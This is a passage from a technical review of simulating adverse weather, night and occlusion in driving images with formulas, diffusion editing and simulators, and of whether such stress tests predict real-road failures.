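For night, the closest match was the brightness corruption, with a correlation of only 0.270, which is unsurprising because this corruption makes images lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to collect bad-weather images, but this goes too far for fog and night. A high correlation also shows only that the networks rank in a similar order on real and simulated images. They could all do much worse in real snow than in simulated snow.

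Fog is hard to imitate with a uniform haze because its effect depends on distance. Foggy Cityscapes, an earlier dataset by Sakaridis and colleagues, uses the distance d of each pixel from the camera:

$$I'(x) = I(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)} + A\,\bigl(1 - e^{-\beta d(x)}\bigr)$$

Here, I is the clear image, A is the brightness of the fog, and β is its density. At the highest density that Michaelis and colleagues tested, 0.02 per metre, a car 20 metres away keeps 67% of its original contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 14%.

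How a road looks in rain or at night depends on more than distance. A wet road reflects tail lights and shop windows, and at night headlights and street lamps light some surfaces while leaving others black. Darkening every pixel produces neither effect. *Sun Off, Lights On* (Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates night by rebuilding the scene of a daytime photograph in three dimensions, estimating the distance, orientation and reflectance of each surface. A separate network finds lamps that could be on at night, in 16 categories such as vehicle front lights. The method then removes the sun, switches lamps on at random in colours measured from real ones, and traces the light rays through the scene.

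Tzevelekakis and colleagues found that these images improved night-time segmentation more than images from competing methods, including diffusion models. But the simulation can reconstruct only what the camera saw, so a building outside the frame reflects no light. The simulation's reflectance network was also trained on indoor scenes.

### Text-guided editing

A diffusion model has learned from photographs what a wet road looks like, so nobody has to write a formula for it. Stable Diffusion builds on the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). It edits a road photograph in these steps:

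1. An encoder compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent image. One position in the grid covers 8 × 8 pixels.
2. The program adds random noise to the latent image. A setting called denoising strength controls how much. At 0.3, with 50 steps in total, the model reverses only the last 15 steps and most of the layout survives. At 1, almost nothing of the photograph remains.
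3. CLIP's text encoder, with its weights frozen, turns a prompt such as "heavy rain, wet road" into a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or part of a word).
4. The denoising network removes the noise step by step. At each step, cross-attention layers compare every position in the latent image with every token and give each pair a weight.
5. A decoder turns the finished latent image back into pixels.

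The weights in step 4 determine where each word takes effect. According to *Training-Free Location-Aware Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023), a region with a high weight for a word will probably show what the word describes. CLIP's encoder accepts only 77 tokens, which limits how detailed a prompt can be. As *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes, later generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux therefore combine CLIP with T5-XXL, a much larger text encoder.

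The prompt alone often has too little effect, so most generators amplify it with classifier-free guidance, a method that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developers replace the condition (a text or a class label) with an empty one for, say, 10% of the images. One network thus learns to predict the noise both with and without a description. During generation, the program runs the network both ways at every step and combines the predictions:

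$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z, c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z, c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here z is the noisy latent image, c is the condition, ε is the predicted noise and w is the guidance strength. Suppose the network predicts 0.30 for one number in the grid with the prompt and 0.20 without it. At w = 0 the result is 0.30, the ordinary prediction. At w = 3 it is 4 × 0.30 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.60, so the prompt's effect grows from 0.10 to 0.40.

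Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the inception score. FID, for which lower is better, compares generated images with real ones, so it gets worse when the generated images lack variety. The inception score is higher when a classifier recognises the images with confidence. FID was 7.27 without guidance, 2.43 at w = 0.3 and 21.53 at w = 4. At the same settings, the inception score was 82, 158 and 421. Strong guidance produced clearer but less varied examples of each class, often with saturated colours. In a driving test that needs rain, too little guidance may leave the road looking dry, and too much may produce the same downpour every time.

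Stronger guidance does not always make an image match its prompt better. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 at guidance scales (1 + w) of 5, 10 and 15. Colour saturation rose from 0.32 to 0.35 and then 0.39, but the CLIP score, which measures how well the image fits its caption, fell slightly, from 16.75 to 16.64 and then 16.63. They attribute the excess colour to guidance amplifying small changes in smooth regions, which add up because they go in the same direction at every step. If a detector fails on a garish, overexposed image of a rainy street, the cause may be the colours rather than the rain.

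Editing a photograph requires a balance between following the instruction and preserving the original. *InstructPix2Pix* (2022) gives each its own scale:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z,\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\bigl[\epsilon(z,c_I,\varnothing) - \epsilon(z,\varnothing,\varnothing)\bigr] + s_T\bigl[\epsilon(z,c_I,c_T) - \epsilon(z,c_I,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The input photograph is c<sub>I</sub>, the instruction is c<sub>T</sub>, and ∅ marks an input the network does not receive. Raising s<sub>I</sub> keeps the result closer to the photograph, and raising s<sub>T</sub> makes the edit stronger. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) uses this model to alter driving images, with an s<sub>T</sub> of 1.65 for "Add raindrops on the camera lens" and 1.9 for dense fog. Both are close to 1, where the instruction is not amplified.

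The best scale also varies from image to image. *Instance-Specific Classifier-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion/Flow-Based Editing* (2026) reports that choosing it for each image preserves the original much better than a fixed default, with almost no loss in how well the edit works. A small network predicts the results at each scale, so the user does not have to generate an edit at every scale.

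### Masks, edge maps and depth maps

Inpainting changes only the part of the picture that the user marks with a mask. In the simplest version, after each denoising step, the program replaces everything outside the mask with the original photograph, noised to the same level. The model then has to draw the new part to fit surroundings that it cannot alter.

SAM or SAM 3 can supply the mask for editing part of a road image. An engineer could then cover the road with snow without changing the cars on it, or insert an object. The mask has to include everything the edit should affect, but SAM's outline of a car leaves out the car's reflection on a wet road. A mask is of little use for simulating fog or darkness, which alter every pixel.

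Other methods constrain the layout of the whole image. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which guides Stable Diffusion with an edge map, a depth map or a segmentation map. ControlNet freezes the original model and trains a copy of its encoding layers to process the map. The copy's output starts at zero, so early training errors do not disturb the frozen model. Training worked with fewer than 50,000 examples and with more than a million.

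For road images, the map that guides the generator determines what the edit preserves. Lane paint is flat, so it does not show up in a depth map, and a generator guided by one could move or erase a lane line and still match the map. An edge map contains the lane lines, but also the hard shadows of a sunny day, which do not belong in fog. The 19-class Cityscapes labels count lane markings as road, so a generator guided by a segmentation map based on them could also redraw the markings.

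### A sensor-fault pipeline with a CLIP filter

*LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (Pasandideh and Rettberg, 2026) combined a language model, an image generator and CLIP to test a lane-following network. The study started with 796 frames of 224 × 224 pixels from JetBot, a small wheeled robot, on a physical track. GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, wrote about 10,000 descriptions of faults, such as rain blurring the lens, glare from direct sun or debris blocking part of the view.

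Stable Diffusion 2.1 then edited the frames to match each description, using a denoising strength taken from the language model's output. CLIP measured the similarity between each edited frame and its description, and the pipeline discarded frames that scored below a threshold. Pasandideh and Rettberg do not give the threshold. The dataset has 350,751 images. The robot's onboard computer cannot run such large models, so it looks up precomputed results in a table, which can help only if the robot already knows which fault it has.

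Pasandideh and Rettberg trained a ResNet-18 to predict the position of the lane centre in an image, using only normal frames. They report evaluating it on 460 fault scenarios but give detailed results for low light, rain and fog.

| Measure | Normal frames | Faulty frames |
|---|---|---|
| R² (share of the variation in lane position that the predictions explain) | about 0.85 | 0.755 to 0.840 |
| Root-mean-square error | about 0.105 | 0.180 to 0.209 |
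| Predictions within 0.10 of the true position | not given | 31% to 45% |
| Predictions within 0.20 | not given | 66% to 75% |

The headline result is a 99% increase in error, from 0.105 to 0.209, but this does not fit the R² values. On the same frames, doubling the error would quadruple the unexplained variation from 0.15 to about 0.60 and lower R² to about 0.40, not the reported 0.755. The faulty frames may have had more varied lane positions, or the two error figures may combine the horizontal and vertical errors differently. Either way, the faults probably did less harm than the 99% figure suggests.

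The scenarios' names are a poor guide to their difficulty, since one called "slight" fog caused the largest error. Pasandideh and Rettberg left a comparison with randomly generated faults to future work, so it's unclear whether the language model's descriptions expose more failures than random faults would.

The CLIP filter can reject a frame that lacks the requested fog, but it cannot check whether the lane has moved. The fault description doesn't mention the lane's position, and CLIP reduces the whole frame to one vector, which a sideways shift of 20 pixels would barely change. The frame keeps the lane position recorded for the original photograph, so if the generator redraws the lane 20 pixels to the left and the network finds it there, the test records a 20-pixel error for a correct answer. Several of the example errors that Pasandideh and Rettberg show are smaller than that, at 13 to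 19 pixels.

The filter also cannot detect when an edit makes the task impossible. For example, fog thick enough to hide the lane completely would match the description "dense fog" very well. Tests in a driving simulator can catch some of these cases, because the simulator has the true shape of the road and can compare it with the edited image.

### Blocked lenses and hidden road users

Dirt on a lens and a van in front of a cyclist both hide part of the scene, but they need different simulations. Dirt stays at the same place in the image as the car moves, and a cleaning system can remove it. According to *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), which uses a generative network to produce images of soiled lenses, a driving system needs to detect soiling to trigger the cleaning. Which road users a van hides depends on where they, the van and the camera are.

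Researchers have simulated blocked lenses in some detail. For *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), the researchers sprayed mud on a transparent film, put the film over a real lens and photographed a white background. They then cut out the mud spots and pasted them onto images from nuScenes and Waymo, another driving dataset. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, used formulas to add dirt, water, scratches and a haze-like soiling to all six cameras. For water, they first blur the image in one direction to imitate streaks and then blend in a layer of droplets:

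$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{I} + \alpha\,O$$

The blurred image is Ĩ, the droplet layer is O, and α takes the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the three severities.

Kumar and colleagues used the same three values for dirt, but a given value altered the image more with dirt than with water. They measured the drop in structural similarity, a score for how closely two images resemble each other, from the clean image to the altered one. The lightest dirt lowered the score by 0.43, almost as much as the heaviest water (0.45), and the heaviest dirt lowered it by 0.88.

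Kumar and colleagues also ran three perception models on the altered data. SimpleBEV's vehicle segmentation score fell from 47.4 to 34.3, BEVCar's map segmentation score from 70.9 to 60.1, and BEVFusion's 3D detection mAP from 56.6 to 48.6. They report only one score per model on the altered data, so the results do not show which kind of contamination did the most harm. The models also performed different tasks, so the size of the drops is weak evidence of which design is most robust.

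There is much less evidence on simulating one road user hiding another. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) represents a vehicle or pedestrian blocking the view with a rectangle at a random position in a Cityscapes image, and enlarges it as severity increases. The rectangle may land on the sky, and it lacks both the shape of a van and any features from which a network could infer that something is behind it. It also makes scoring ambiguous. When a van covers a child, the correct label for those pixels is "van", but they are still labeled "child" in the original photograph's annotations.

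Occluded nuScenes has a similar problem with LiDAR. To imitate a vehicle blocking the laser scanner, its scripts delete all points within a chosen angle, such as 30 degrees ahead. A real lorry would reflect the laser and appear in the data. The rectangle and the deleted points therefore test how a network copes with missing data, not whether it can predict that a pedestrian may step out from behind a vehicle. Inserting a realistic vehicle in front of a labelled pedestrian would be closer to the real situation.

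### How realistic the simulated weather looks

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compares rule-based and generative methods on the same 40 clear-day ACDC photographs. The rule-based methods are two libraries, imgaug and albumentations. The generative methods are four image editors that follow written instructions: Qwen Image Edit Plus (Alibaba), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) and Flux Kontext (Black Forest Labs).

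Three vision-language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the images, with no human judges. Each model received the original and altered images and accepted the altered one only if the weather looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The table gives the acceptance rate as a percentage of about 120 judgments for each method and condition. The rain figures for Flux and both libraries, and the snow figure for imgaug, are calculated from the study's averages and failure counts.

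| Images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ACDC photographs | 99 | 93 | 92 | 100 |
| Qwen | 98 | 93 | 93 | 96 |
| Gemini | 92 | 87 | 86 | 96 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 92 | 82 | 86 | 84 |
| Flux | 74 | 66 | 93 | 18 |
| albumentations | 64 | 17 | 3 | 13 |
| imgaug | 62 | 19 | 8 | 16 |

The rule-based libraries satisfied the judges more than half the time only in fog, which can be imitated passably by lowering the contrast. The libraries use simple operations such as adding noise and reducing brightness, so the result does not apply to distance-based fog or ray-traced night scenes. Flux did about as badly as the libraries at night because it often made the scene almost completely black.

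Qwen's edited images scored about as high as real photographs, but the judges assessed the two differently. They saw each real photograph alone and rated only its weather. They may also have favoured the edited images because the weather in them was heavier, since light rain in a real photograph is easy to miss.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99% of the real photographs but only 44% of the altered images, while Claude accepted 76% of the altered images and GPT-4o 72%. Gemini accepted 85% of Qwen's images, and the other two judges accepted 99.7% on average. The four editors ranked in the same order with or without Gemini as a judge, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

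Ruck and colleagues also measured realism with CLIP's image features. They fitted a distribution to the features of real ACDC images for each condition, then calculated each altered image's distance from it. To cancel out what all bad-weather street scenes have in common, they subtracted the distance to a distribution fitted to all four conditions.

This measure also favoured the generative editors, but it failed on some images. All three judges rejected nearly black night scenes from Flux, which had distances of 92 to 142 from the real images. They accepted night scenes from Gemini and Qwen with visible streets and lit lamps, which had distances of 337 to 406. Some rain images with a blue tint and no sign of water were also very close to the real ones. A threshold on this distance would therefore keep the black frames and discard the usable ones.

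The generative editors' main weakness was that they sometimes changed the scene. Altered content was the only reason for 74% of the rejections of GPT-Image-1's images and 67% of those of Qwen's, while 97.5% of the rejections of imgaug's images were only for unrealistic weather. The judges rejected few of Qwen's images, so these rejections for altered content alone made up about 3.5% of all judgments on them, compared with about 11% for GPT-Image-1. In one of Qwen's fog images, a black car and a white van had disappeared from the road. If the original labels were kept, a detector that correctly found no vehicles there would be scored as missing two.

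## Stress tests with generated images, and whether they predict failures on real roads

Scoring a network on individual altered photographs shows how many mistakes it makes, but not how those mistakes would affect a moving car. A run of small steering errors in the same direction can take the car out of its lane, even though a single wrong value may do no harm. A closed-loop test shows these effects because the driving system's commands move the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. Driving simulators can run such tests, but each offers only the weather, lighting and scenery that its developers built. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion models to add conditions to an existing simulator.

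### Editing the camera image inside a simulator

Each step of the test works as follows:

1. The simulator renders the view from the car's camera.
2. An image model redraws the view in a new condition, such as night or a desert, while trying to keep the road as it was.
3. A separate check compares the road in the two images and discards the new one if the road has changed.
4. The driving system receives only the redrawn image and returns its command.
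5. The simulator carries out the command in its own unedited world, moves the car and renders the next view.

The simulator's physics engine still tracks the car, so the test records exactly when the car leaves the lane or hits something. Video generators that produce a whole drive learn their physics from footage, and Baresi and colleagues warn that these generators can get collisions wrong.

Changing the image does not change the road grip. On a generated snowy road, the car would steer and brake as if on dry asphalt, so the test could not show how the system handles snow. Baresi and colleagues therefore left snow and rain out of the conditions they generated. They kept "winter" only as a change of scenery.

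They compared three ways of redrawing the view. Instruction editing gives InstructPix2Pix the whole image and a command such as "add trees". They set the text guidance scale to 10 and the image guidance scale to 2, so the instruction had far more weight than in the weather edits described earlier, which used text scales below 2. This method doesn't constrain the shape of the road, and a high text scale can widen or bend it.

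Inpainting keeps every road pixel. The simulator supplies an exact mask of the road, and Stable Diffusion repaints everything else to match a prompt. The road keeps its original lighting, which may clash with a night-time background.

Inpainting with refinement is meant to remove this mismatch. It adds 50% noise to the inpainted image, and ControlNet then denoises the whole image, including the road. An edge map of the original simulator image keeps the outlines roughly in place.

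### Rejecting images with a changed road

The check uses a small segmentation network to mark the road pixels in both the original and the redrawn image. A metric called OC-TSS then scores the similarity of the two masks from 0 (completely different) to 1 (equivalent). Baresi and colleagues discarded every image that scored below 0.9. They chose this threshold using 150 simulator images that they had sorted by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. They wanted a value that separated the groups, and preferred losing some good images to keeping bad ones.

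By this check, 52% of the instruction edits were valid, compared with 88% of the refined images and more than 99% of the plain inpainted ones. The inpainting figure is high because the method copies the road pixels from the original.

Baresi and colleagues tested the check by showing people 108 pairs of original and redrawn images and asking whether the road was the same. Half of the redrawn images had passed the check. For 87 pairs, at least two-thirds of the participants gave the same answer. The check had accepted 51 of these, and people judged that the road had changed in 3 of the 51.

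The study reports this as an error of 3%, or 3 of the 87 pairs. Those 3 images are 6% of the accepted images, which are the ones a driving system would receive, and 13% of the 23 images in which the road had actually changed. The check also rejected 16 of the 64 good images, which slows the work but does not distort the test. These figures leave out the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

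### A faster network for the loop

Diffusion models are too slow for a simulator that needs a new image at every step. They took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds to redraw one frame, and consecutive frames could look very different. Baresi and colleagues addressed both problems with knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Their small network was a CycleGAN, which translates images from one style to another in a single pass. They trained a separate CycleGAN for each combination of condition and editing strategy, using 2,000 pairs of original and redrawn images. Because one network with fixed weights redraws every frame, the scenery changes less between frames.

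The CycleGAN needed 12 milliseconds per frame. With it, a run of 2,000 simulation steps took 16.0 minutes instead of 15.7, an increase of 2%, while running the diffusion models directly took 53 to 77 minutes. The 2% excludes training, which took more than 150 GPU-hours for 36 of these networks. The people in the study judged images from the diffusion models, so their answers are weaker evidence about the CycleGAN images that the driving systems received.

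### Failures in the Udacity and CARLA simulators

Baresi and colleagues picked nine conditions that differed in how closely they resembled the driving systems' training images. They measured the resemblance by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on those images. It rebuilds images poorly when they differ from the ones it was trained on. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were closest to the training images, autumn, desert and winter scenes were intermediate, and dust storm, forest and night scenes were furthest away.

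Four lane-keeping systems then drove in the Udacity simulator under each of the nine conditions with each of the three editing strategies, for a total of 108 runs. Three of the systems (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) use convolutional networks, and the fourth uses a vision transformer. The runs produced 519 lane departures and 81 collisions, or 600 failures in total. That is about 20 times as many as the 31 failures under the simulator's own conditions. The table sums the study's counts for the four systems.

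| Editing strategy | Familiar conditions | Intermediate | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing. In a second survey, people rated its images as the least realistic, and by the autoencoder's measure they were the furthest from the training data. Some of these failures may therefore have been caused by strange images rather than by night or dust. The two inpainting methods produced 189 failures, about six times as many as the simulator's own conditions. This ratio is also hard to interpret, because it compares 72 runs with an unstated number of baseline runs covering fewer conditions.

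The generated images also caused failures in new places. Under the simulator's own conditions, no system failed in more than 17.5% of the track's 40 sectors. Under instruction editing in unfamiliar conditions, Epoch failed in 87.5% of them, well beyond a few sharp bends. Epoch also steered much more smoothly than under normal conditions, so smooth steering is a poor sign of safe driving.

When Baresi and colleagues continued training the systems on a mixture of original and generated images, failures under the simulator's own conditions fell by 35.2% on average and by up to 81.7% in fog. This is evidence that the generated images contain useful information, not just oddities, although the improvement was again measured in a simulator.

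They also tried the method in CARLA, a city traffic simulator, with InterFuser, a driving system that combines three cameras with LiDAR. City driving depends on more than the road, so the inpainting also preserved vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights, and the check required a score of at least 0.9 for each of these classes. The LiDAR data needed no editing because the objects stayed where they were. In ten scenarios, InterFuser ran no red lights and hit nothing under CARLA's default conditions, but it ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles under the generated conditions. The test took 20% longer, partly because it had to redraw three larger images at each step.

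Some of the red-light violations may not be InterFuser's mistakes. A mask of traffic lights shows where the lights are but not which colour is lit. The CycleGAN redraws the whole frame, so it could dim or recolour a lamp without failing the check, and InterFuser might then be right to drive on. Comparing the redrawn lamps with the simulator's signals would show how often the CycleGAN changed them.

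### Changing one feature at a time

When a model fails on a generated image of a desert, it is unclear whether the sand, the light or the missing trees caused the failure. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the cause by varying semantic features, which are scene properties that a person can name, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead.

The method starts from a written rule with a condition and a required behaviour. One rule forbids the car to accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. The colour of that vehicle is irrelevant to the rule, so changing it should not change the network's behaviour. A test then proceeds in rounds:

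1. The user lists the irrelevant features as a tree, for example "vehicle in front", divided into type and colour, with specific colours below that.
2. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, changes one feature in images for which the network obeys the rule.
3. The program runs the network on the edited images and keeps those for which it now breaks the rule.
4. A vision-language model compares each of these images with its original and describes what changed. The program groups descriptions with similar meanings.
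5. The most common changes become the features for the next round.

The descriptions can include features the user did not think of. In the vehicle test, the model identified teal as a colour that led to failures, although teal was not on the original list.

Mozumder and colleagues tested three networks: one that predicts steering and acceleration from CARLA images, a YOLOv8 detector for a NASA rover that drives on campus paths, and a segmentation network that finds big rocks in photographs from Mars. For each rule and feature, they edited 100 images ten times each. They varied the type and colour of the vehicle ahead, the natural and man-made background, and, for the Mars photographs, the weather and surface.

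| Change to the scene | Rule the driving network should follow | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead becomes green | Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | 39.7% |
| Vehicle ahead becomes blue | Same | 11.3% |
| Vehicle ahead becomes a truck | Same | 10.5% |
| Vehicle ahead becomes a green truck | Same | 25.5% |
| Different lighting | Accelerate at a green light with a clear lane | 19.2% |
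| Different lighting | Do not steer left out of the leftmost lane | 29.1% |
| Different traffic-light pole | Same | 26.7% |
| Different lighting and traffic-light pole | Same | 51.3% |

Combining changes sometimes caused more failures and sometimes fewer. Changing the lighting and the pole together caused nearly twice as many failures as changing either alone, but a green truck caused fewer failures than a green vehicle in general. On Mars, a dust storm caused 2.4% of tests to fail, while strong winds and sun glare caused no failures.

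The average failure rate was 16.3%, excluding the combinations of rule and feature that caused no failures in the first round. Changing the background had no effect on four of the seven driving rules. For the other three, changing the whole background at once made the network fail in 64%, 86% and 90% of tests.

Edits that broke the rule's condition, for example by removing the green light, were too rare to explain failure rates of 86% or 90%. Mozumder and colleagues checked with separately trained classifiers, which found the condition still present in 93.4% of all edited images and 91.3% of the driving ones. A more likely problem is image style. The driving network had trained only on CARLA's rendered images, while the editor produces photorealistic scenery, so the network may fail on a large edit because the style has changed. The tests also score single images, so they do not show whether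 the car would have recovered in the next frame.

### From simulated failures to real ones

Neither of these studies included a test in a real car to see whether the failures would happen again. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. It explains that a simulation gives false confidence if it is easier than reality, because the system passes and later fails on the road. Errors in the simulation can also cause false alarms, where the system fails for reasons that will never occur on the road. Many of the instruction-editing failures could be false alarms.

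How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer looking for weaknesses can inspect each failure and dismiss the false alarms, though this takes time. Choosing between two versions of a system requires the simulation to rank them correctly. Estimating how often a system will fail on the road also requires the simulated failure rate to be accurate.

Most studies in the review offer little evidence for the last of these. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into four groups: sensor and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 of the 235 studies covered more than one group, and three covered all four. To show that an unrealistic reflection matters, for instance, a study would have to trace its effect from the image to the steering command and then to the test result.

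Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to simulate. One of them added that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for the car's computer. A test of the original network would miss such changes, however realistic its images.

*Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark, pairs each unfamiliar situation with a familiar one at the same place and in the same traffic, so a drop in performance must come from the one thing that differs. The paper does not argue that its results transfer directly to real roads.

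The evidence that simulated images can rank networks is better. In the comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues described earlier, simulated corruptions ranked segmentation networks well overall and for snow, but poorly for fog and night. A network's worst score across the corruptions predicted its score on ACDC's real bad weather slightly better than its average score did.

Simulated frost, which overlays a photograph of frost on the image, predicted scores in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. A corruption can evidently be a useful predictor without imitating the weather, perhaps because frosted and foggy images lose similar detail. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a corruption is realistic.

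Generated images can also rank networks. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ordinary images from the segmentation networks' own domain, then used it to generate scenes in unfamiliar conditions. The networks' scores on these images correlated highly with their scores on real images of unfamiliar conditions. This supports stress testing more strongly than a count of failures does, because the comparison includes real data.

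A correct ranking still does not give a failure rate. For simulated scores x and real scores y of several networks, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation formula subtracts the mean of each set and divides by its spread, so it ignores how high the scores are. Suppose three networks score 70, 60 and 50 in simulated snow and 45, 35 and 25 in real snow. The correlation is 1, yet the simulation overstates every score by 25 points. Correcting for that requires labelled images of real snow, which the simulation was meant to replace. The simulated scores also depend on the chosen severity. Agnihotri and colleagues used only severity 3 of 5, because an earlier study had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, and they therefore limit their conclusion to relative comparisons.

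An overall failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure}\mid c)$$

Here c is a condition, such as a dust storm or a clear day. Suppose a system fails in 10% of dust-storm drives and 0.01% of other drives, and one drive in 10,000 takes place in a dust storm. Dust storms then contribute 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and other drives contribute about 0.01, ten times as much. A test with equal numbers of both would give a failure rate of about 5%. The Udacity runs included as many dust storms as sunny days, so their 600 failures cannot be converted into a failure rate on real roads.

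### Whether the network relies on the same parts of the image

A network can give the same answer for a real and a synthetic image for different reasons. It might follow the lane lines in a photograph but the edge of the sky in the synthetic version, and then pass a simulated test but fail on a road with a different skyline. Two papers from one team measure whether the reasons match, a property the team calls mechanism parity. The earlier paper, *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), compares the reasons in terms of objects such as road or sky.

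Both papers find the reasons by searching for a small change to the image that alters the network's output. Let x be the original image, x′ the changed one, and s a single number that summarises the output, such as the steering value. The search minimises

$$J(x') = \bigl(s(x')-s_{\text{target}}\bigr)^2 + w\,\mathrm{mean}\,|x'-x| + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The first term pushes the output towards a target value, the second keeps the change small, and the third, total variation, keeps the image smooth. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), the target is 0.1 away from the network's original output. The program keeps the image with the smallest change among those in the search that achieve at least 80% of this shift.

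The decisive map shows how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colours. High values mark the regions that had to change to alter the output. The program averages the map over a 16 × 16 grid and does the same for the synthetic image. The mean squared difference between the two grids is called decisive-feature fidelity (DFF). Despite the name, a lower value means the network relied on more similar regions in the two images.

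C-DFF, the concept version, breaks the comparison down by class. A segmentation network assigns each grid cell one of the 19 Cityscapes classes. The program then averages the decisive map over the cells of each class, which gives 19 numbers per image, and takes the mean squared difference between the real and synthetic sets. Suppose the value for road falls from 0.030 in the photograph to 0.010 in the synthetic image, and the value for sky rises from 0.005 to 0.015. If nothing else changes, C-DFF is (0.020² + 0.010²) / 19, or about 0.000026. The separate differences are more useful than this single score, because a developer can see from them that the sky gained influence and the road lost it.

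Safaei and colleagues applied this to 2,126 pairs of images from KITTI, which contains real driving recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy that follows the same camera path. They tested a steering network and two outputs of YOLOP, a network that marks the drivable area and lane lines. For the steering network, terrain, walls and sky mattered more in the rendered images, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings mattered less.

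The steering result is uncertain, however. In a check on 50 images, the search for the steering network typically stopped 0.40 from its target, but Safaei and colleagues' criterion for success was 0.08. The two YOLOP searches stopped within 0.01 of their targets.

In the later paper, Safaei and colleagues measured how often a generated image seems faithful while the network relies on different regions. They trained ten versions of ControlNet to generate driving scenes from Virtual KITTI's segmentation maps, then tested each version on 96 pairs with the same three network outputs, for a total of 2,880 cases. In 426 of these (14.8%), the image ranked high for apparent faithfulness but the decisive regions differed more than in most other cases.

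Faithfulness here is relative. The ranking combines how closely the generated image resembles the Virtual KITTI render with how closely the network's output on the generated image matches its output on the real photograph. For lane lines, the average agreement between outputs was only 0.12 out of 1, so one of the paper's examples, with an agreement of 0.20, counts as highly faithful. Some of the 426 cases would not be considered faithful by ordinary standards.

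If the two rankings were unrelated, about 13.5% of cases (389 of 2,880) would fall into this group by chance, and the observed count is 37 higher. The count mainly shows that apparent faithfulness carries almost no information about the decisive regions. The correlations support this. If matching outputs meant matching reasons, output agreement and DFF would have a strong negative correlation, but Safaei and colleagues measured +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines, and values close to zero on 60 further pairs from two other scenes.

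The lack of a relationship could also mean that DFF is mostly noise, so Safaei and colleagues tested it on a case with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering network to rely on a small patch added to the images, whose brightness encoded the correct steering value. They trained a second copy on images with an uninformative patch, so it had to use the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The first copy's decisive map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, and that copy's DFF from the original network was 2.1 times the second copy's. DFF can therefore detect when a network gives the right answer for the wrong reason, at least for steering. A similar test did not work for the two YOLOP outputs.

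The evidence is limited in other ways that Safaei and colleagues set out themselves:

- The 96 pairs come from only three scenes, 54 of them from a single one, and the two additional scenes belong to the same dataset. The confidence intervals for some averages are almost half as wide as the averages themselves.
- When they replaced the search with a different way of finding the decisive regions, the DFF values agreed well for the drivable area (a rank correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). The lack of a strong link with output agreement remained, but the score of any particular generator is unreliable.
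- Three of the ten generators, all trained with a steering objective, produced poor images. Removing them did not create a link between outputs and reasons.
- Training generators to lower DFF or C-DFF brought no significant improvement over ordinary training, contrary to the team's earlier result with a different method.

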